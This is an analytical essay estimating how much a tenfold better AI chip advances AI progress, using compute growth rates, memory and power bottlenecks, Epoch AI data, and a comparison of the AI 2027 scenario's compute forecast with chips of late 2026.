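After the switch to a tenfold better chip, computing power still grows 2.5-fold a year. It is 10 instead of 1 at the start, 25 instead of 2.5 a year later, and 62.5 instead of 6.25 the year after that. The lead over the old chip stays at 2.5 years. If each tenfold increase in computing power improves AI capabilities by roughly the same amount, the chip shifts the curve of capabilities over time to the left without making it steeper.

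A new kind of chip would raise the later growth rate only if it kept improving faster than the chips it replaced. Custom circuits and shorter number formats probably won't make that happen, because designers can't keep repeating those gains.

A better chip also matters more when companies can't expand as quickly by buying more of the old ones. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, faster than You's figure for new sales. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth 1.9 years of growth instead of 2.5. If growth slowed to 1.7-fold a year, the same gain would be worth 4.3 years.

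### When money isn't the limit

In the formula, k is the gain per dollar, which is right only if money is what limits computing power. If companies can't get enough memory, packaging or electricity, k has to be the gain per gigabyte of memory, per packaged chip or per watt.

Whether OpenAI's Jalapeño chip would increase a company's inference capacity depends on whether the company is short of electricity or chips. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño does 1.7 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB300, but only about 85% as much per chip. If a company is short of electricity, switching all its inference to Jalapeño would add as much capacity as about seven months of growth. If it can get only a fixed number of chips of either kind, switching would set it back about two months.

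In *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) treated packaging and HBM as the tightest limits on chip production. He expected the capacity for each to double every year, but lowered this to 1.65-fold growth in usable output because newer designs are harder to make. Wafers were plentiful by comparison. AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and Dean expected their share to stay below about 40% through 2027. After that, he expected wafers to become the limit and growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25-fold a year. Combined with his 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency, that would give the 1.7-fold yearly growth used above.

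Manufacturers are trying to postpone that slowdown. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand capacity, and that customers were still asking for more.

Memory and arithmetic can each limit the same machine, depending on how many users it serves. Epoch AI calculated this for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The rack can prepare the next users' prompts while it writes the current users' answers, so its arithmetic units and its memory work at the same time, and the slower of the two sets the pace. For B users, the time in milliseconds is

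the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (memory)

With 400 users, arithmetic takes 600 milliseconds and memory takes 1,069, so doubling the arithmetic speed gains nothing, while doubling the memory speed makes the rack 1.8 times as fast. With 2,000 users, arithmetic takes 3,000 milliseconds and memory 1,869, so only faster arithmetic helps. Nvidia's next version, the GB300, does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic with the same memory bandwidth, which helps the rack with 2,000 users but not the one with 400.

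These times assume that the hardware runs at its rated speeds. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs, the GPUs reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth, partly because the bandwidth figure also includes delays between GPUs. Memory and communication therefore limit speed more in practice than the ratings suggest.

The shortage may also be getting worse. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold better chip used for all inference would offset the widening gap for about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln(10 / 3.4)). The demand figure is weak because it comes mainly from total token counts at Google and other providers, which mix large models with small, cheap ones.

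### Algorithms, experiments and people

Researchers also improve AI by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms have the same effect as tripling computing power every year. Effective computing power then grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year, and a tenfold better chip provides ln 10 / ln 7.5 ≈ 1.1 years of growth instead of 2.5.

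That calculation treats algorithms as independent of chips, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments were the only limit on algorithmic progress, a laboratory that got its computing power 2.5 years early would eventually get its algorithms 2.5 years early too. The chip in this example therefore saves between 1.1 and 2.5 years, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on large experiments.

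OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Losing 30% of its computing power seems to hurt a team roughly as much as losing 40% of its staff.

A standard economic formula can turn these answers into numbers. Suppose research output is C^a × L^b, where C is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and a + b = 1, so that doubling both doubles the output. If the two losses are equally bad, then

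0.7^a = 0.6^b, which gives a ≈ 0.59 and b ≈ 0.41

With the same staff, twice the computing power would then produce 1.5 times as much research, and ten times the computing power would produce 3.9 times as much. The estimate for a doubling is more trustworthy because the researchers were asked about losing a third of their computing power, which is closer in size to a doubling than to a tenfold increase. The question was also hypothetical, and people may find it easier to imagine losing colleagues than chips, or the reverse.

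By the same formula, a team without agents would produce 0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.81 times as much, so the agents make research about 1.2 times as fast in the researchers' judgment.

A shortage of data can also slow progress. Faster chips help where a model can generate its own training data and a program can check it, as in mathematics and coding, but much less where the data has to come from people or laboratory experiments.

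### Inference capacity grew faster than raw computing power

Li reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from memory, links between chips and shorter number formats.

Most of the 4.6-fold growth in AI chip capacity came from Nvidia's GPUs rather than specialised inference chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the newer Blackwell models, the B300 and GB300, supplied 47% of agent capacity in mid-2026, and the B200 and GB200 another 26%. Blackwell chips had only half of the total peak computing power, so they provided 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak computing power as all other chips combined.

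Google's Ironwood TPU made the largest identifiable contribution of any chip built only for neural networks. Without its 14% share, and with nothing bought in its place, capacity would have grown about 4.0-fold instead of 4.6-fold. On a log scale, Ironwood accounts for about a tenth of the growth. It would account for less if Google would otherwise have bought GPUs.

The total probably leaves out the most specialized chips, because Epoch AI's sales data don't cover Groq, Cerebras, Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA. Adding Cerebras would change the total only slightly, since its revenue is small, but adding Meta's hundreds of thousands of chips might make a noticeable difference.

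Growth in total capacity is likely to slow. The index rates the GB300, a Blackwell system, at eight times the H200, but the jump to Blackwell was a one-off gain of the kind described above. Nvidia's next system, the VR200, is rated at only about 2.2 times the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity.

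### AI 2027's forecast of a million AI researchers

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Its compute forecast is a useful test case because it depends explicitly on a specialised chip. In the summary, Dean expects a leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. He reaches this in several steps:

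1. The world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents.
2. The leading company uses 15% to 20% of it, up from about 5% at the end of 2024.
3. The company spends 6% of its share, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, on running AI researchers.
4. It runs them mostly on specialised inference chips, which have twice as much memory bandwidth per unit of computing power as the H100.

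Dean's detailed table gives lower figures than the summary. It lists 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens a second. If a token is about three quarters of a word, each copy produces roughly 320 words a second, compared with 500 in the summary. The total output is about 40% of what the summary implies.

The company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In Dean's example, 1,000 of the chips could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion weights at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of about 15, for the same reason that batching lowers the cost per token on GPUs.

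Dean expects Nvidia's 2027 GPU to have about 6 times the H100's computing power and 5.3 times its bandwidth. If the company used these GPUs instead of the specialised chip, with the same total computing power, it would have 2.3 times less bandwidth, enough to run about 265,000 copies at the same speed. Dean expects the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, so it would make up the difference in about eight months.

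The benefit is smaller still if HBM is the scarce input, as Dean believes. Each of the 360 HBM stacks on his specialised chip supplies 2 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for each stack on the Nvidia GPU. That is only 1.25 times as much bandwidth per stack, which is worth about two months.

### The forecast compared with the chips of late 2026

Dean's chip would be about 60 times the size of an H100, with memory stacked directly on top of the processor. Cerebras makes chips of that size, but they hold 44 gigabytes of SRAM, while Dean's would hold 17.8 terabytes of HBM. The inference chips that large companies had designed by late 2026 look more like ordinary accelerators than like Dean's chip. The table counts H100-equivalents by bit-operations, as Dean does.

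| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's 2027 inference chip | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño, improved version | 3.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Google TPU 8i | 2.6 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 12.7 | 22 | 1.7 |

Jalapeño has less bandwidth relative to its computing power than Dean assumed, mainly because it has so much fast 4-bit arithmetic. The design Dean imagined hasn't appeared, but Jalapeño, a much more conventional chip, already provides 15.4 terabytes a second per large die, compared with 12 for Dean's chip.

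It is more doubtful that OpenAI will have enough chips in time. Matching the total bandwidth of Dean's 10,000 chips would take about 470,000 Jalapeños, drawing around 580 megawatts, nearly twice what OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to install at one site. Most of the first generation isn't due until late 2027, and OpenAI will also need many of these chips to serve customers. It could reach Dean's figure by adding Cerebras systems and GPUs, but if it uses only Jalapeños, the forecast looks too early, perhaps by several months or a year.

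Total chip production is ahead of Dean's forecast. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply sales of about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, compared with a forecast of 11 million. Another year of 2.5-fold growth would bring 2026 to about 39 million, compared with a forecast of 25 million. Some of this lead doesn't help with training in 16-bit numbers, because measuring chips in bit-operations counts the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic in full.

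Compute spending is also on or ahead of schedule. Dean expected the leading company's compute costs to reach $40 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending at close to that annual rate in the third quarter, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

### From more copies to faster research

AI systems' research abilities are further from the forecast than the chips they run on. In Dean's table, AI makes research four times as fast in early 2027, when it can outperform human programmers, and 2,000 times as fast by the end of that year. The survey of OpenAI's researchers implied a speed-up of about 1.2 times in late 2026. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13%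 in March. That is rapid improvement, but little time remains to reach a fourfold speed-up by early 2027.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the gap is widening. He looked at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or the trend on standard test tasks predicted. The leaders of the AI Futures Project have since updated their forecasts, but Naam writes that they still expect a rapid takeoff fairly soon. Four months at one company is a short record, and OpenAI's success rates are estimates. Still, tasks from inside a laboratory are better evidence about research than test problems with neat, checkable answers.

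If agents do become much better, a faster chip could be worth more than the formula suggests, because better AI would help to produce the next improvement. Suppose that getting one year ahead lets AI save a further f years, that this saves another f² years, and so on. The total gain is then

1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f) years

Suppose faster AI progress speeds up further research, and each round of this feedback saves a fraction f of the time saved in the round before. With f = 0.2, a one-year lead grows to 1.25 years, and with f = 0.5 it grows to two. If f reached 1, each round would save at least as much time as the last, and progress would keep accelerating until some other resource ran out. Nobody has measured f directly. The feedback would amplify the gain from a better algorithm just as much as the gain from a better chip, and it works slowly through hardware because new chips still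 take many months to manufacture.

Computing power for experiments could be the next bottleneck. Dean keeps the AI researchers at 6% of the company's computing power because he expects plenty of research labour but too little computing power to test the ideas it produces. In late 2027 he assigns 35% to experiments, 22% to generating training data, 20% to training, 13% to customers and 4% to monitoring.

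That division gives a more realistic estimate of a fast inference chip's effect. If a chip made only the AI researchers ten times cheaper to run, the company could move 5.4% of its computing power to experiments and do about 15% more of them. If the chip also made data generation, customer service and monitoring ten times cheaper, it would free about 40% of the company's computing power. Training and experiments together could then grow 1.7-fold, which would take a little over five months at the company's normal growth rate. A chip that made all the work ten times cheaper, including training and experiments, would be equivalent to 1.9 years of normal growth.
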